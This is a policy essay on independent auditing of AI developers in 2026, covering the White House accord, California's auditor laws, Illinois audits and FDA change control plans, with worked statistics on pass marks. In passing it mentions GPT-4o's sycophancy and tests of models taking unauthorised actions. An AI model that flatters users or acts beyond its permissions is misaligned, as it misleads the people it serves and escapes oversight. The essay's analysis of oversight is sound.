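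On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who would assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). A committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

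Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and will presumably pay it. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that released a model despite a bad report would break its promise but not the law. The board committee could stop the release, and reporting directly to the board might help an auditor whose findings managers would rather ignore.

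Two California laws that the governor signed on September 9, 2026, regulate independent AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", but the laws only set conditions for auditors whom a developer chooses to hire or whom another law requires. One such law makes operators of companion chatbots undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

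The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to register with the state from January 1, 2029. They may not audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, although they may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the work being audited. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

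These rules resemble the formal safeguards that failed in Gujarat, where plants also chose and paid their auditors. California's law doesn't assign auditors at random or have anyone repeat a sample of their work, but it lets people report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

One potentially very useful provision requires the audit report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access that the auditor had. If a developer refused to let the auditor run the unreleased model, the report would have to mention it. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer, so the public may never see it.

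The bigger limitation is that these audits focus on a company's existing controls and procedures. A covered audit under the California law examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor also describes whether the company followed its own safety standards, where those fall within the audit's scope. Under the White House accord, auditors similarly check that existing controls work. An audit of this kind in April 2025 might have confirmed that OpenAI ran every evaluation its process required before updating GPT-4o. That process did not require a sycophancy test, so the audit could have been accurate and favourable even though the model was harmful. An auditor who ran new tests, or asked which tests were missing, would have been more likely to find the problem.

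A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, who must show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a developer for harm that its model caused, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That would encourage developers to get audits, but it could also encourage them to look for an auditor who will give them a clean report. Verifiers must report their methods and relevant funding sources to the state each year, which may make this behavior easier to notice.

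Governor Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up both laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports new deadlines of May 1, 2027 for the verifiers' criteria and December 1, 2027 for key work on the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked experts to consider placing verifiers permanently inside AI companies.

The recommendations that followed on November 18 go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards and require independent safety testing at every stage from training to deployment, and would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would address both weaknesses of the current audits, because independent testers would produce new evidence and the state could act on it. But the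 power to shut down a dangerous model is different from the power to withhold permission beforehand, and the legislature has not yet enacted any of the recommendations.

Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. A yearly audit can find weaknesses in how a company tests its models, but it is too infrequent to check each release. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The usefulness of the audits will also depend heavily on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors run their own tests.

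The federal government has instead asked for early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an order in June 2026 requested a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary too. A month allows many tests, but testers who find a serious fault can only ask the developer to delay the release.

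No data exist yet on whether any of these arrangements reduces harm. The accord and OpenAI's agreements are weeks old, and neither California's registry nor the Illinois audits have begun. Early results will be hard to interpret because an auditor with good access will probably find more problems than one with poor access, even at a safer company.

### Approving the test before the change exists

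US medical device regulation offers an alternative. A manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device before selling the new version. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying each time.

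Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing section should specify the data and measurements to be used and the results a new version must achieve.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a test set never used for training. If a version finds only 86%, the company can't release it under the plan. The regulator has already approved the test and the pass mark, so whether each version can be released depends on its test result. The company also can't lower the pass mark after seeing a disappointing result. Outsiders can't rule out that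 OpenAI does this when it makes its own release decisions.

The test has to include enough bleeds that an inadequate version is unlikely to pass by luck. With only 50 bleeds, a version that would find 85% of bleeds in the long run has a 22% chance of passing. With 200 bleeds, the chance falls to about 3%. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If the company tried five such versions on the 50-bleed test and their results were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one passed. A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

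The manufacturer still runs the tests, so the system also depends on honest reporting. The plan covers only changes that someone foresaw, so it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which people use for almost anything. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in 2024, the plan might have left out sycophancy for the same reason that the company's release process did. But a plan could cover faults that developers already know about. For example, a regulator could require that a new model take unauthorised actions no more often than the previous one, on a test that the developer hasn't seen.

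The FDA authorises many AI medical devices without clinical validation, which is evidence from patients that a device works as intended. The usual route to authorisation mainly requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study linked recalls to a lack of clinical validation.

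The link is plausible, since a fault that doesn't appear on the developer's own data may appear as soon as hospitals use the device. But the study is observational, and companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may have been worse, or more hospitals may have used them and noticed faults. A poor device that few people use can avoid a recall because nobody finds the problem. The high share of early recalls may partly reflect that many devices were too new to have had a late one. The study didn't test whether change control plans make updates safer, which would require comparing similar devices with and without them.
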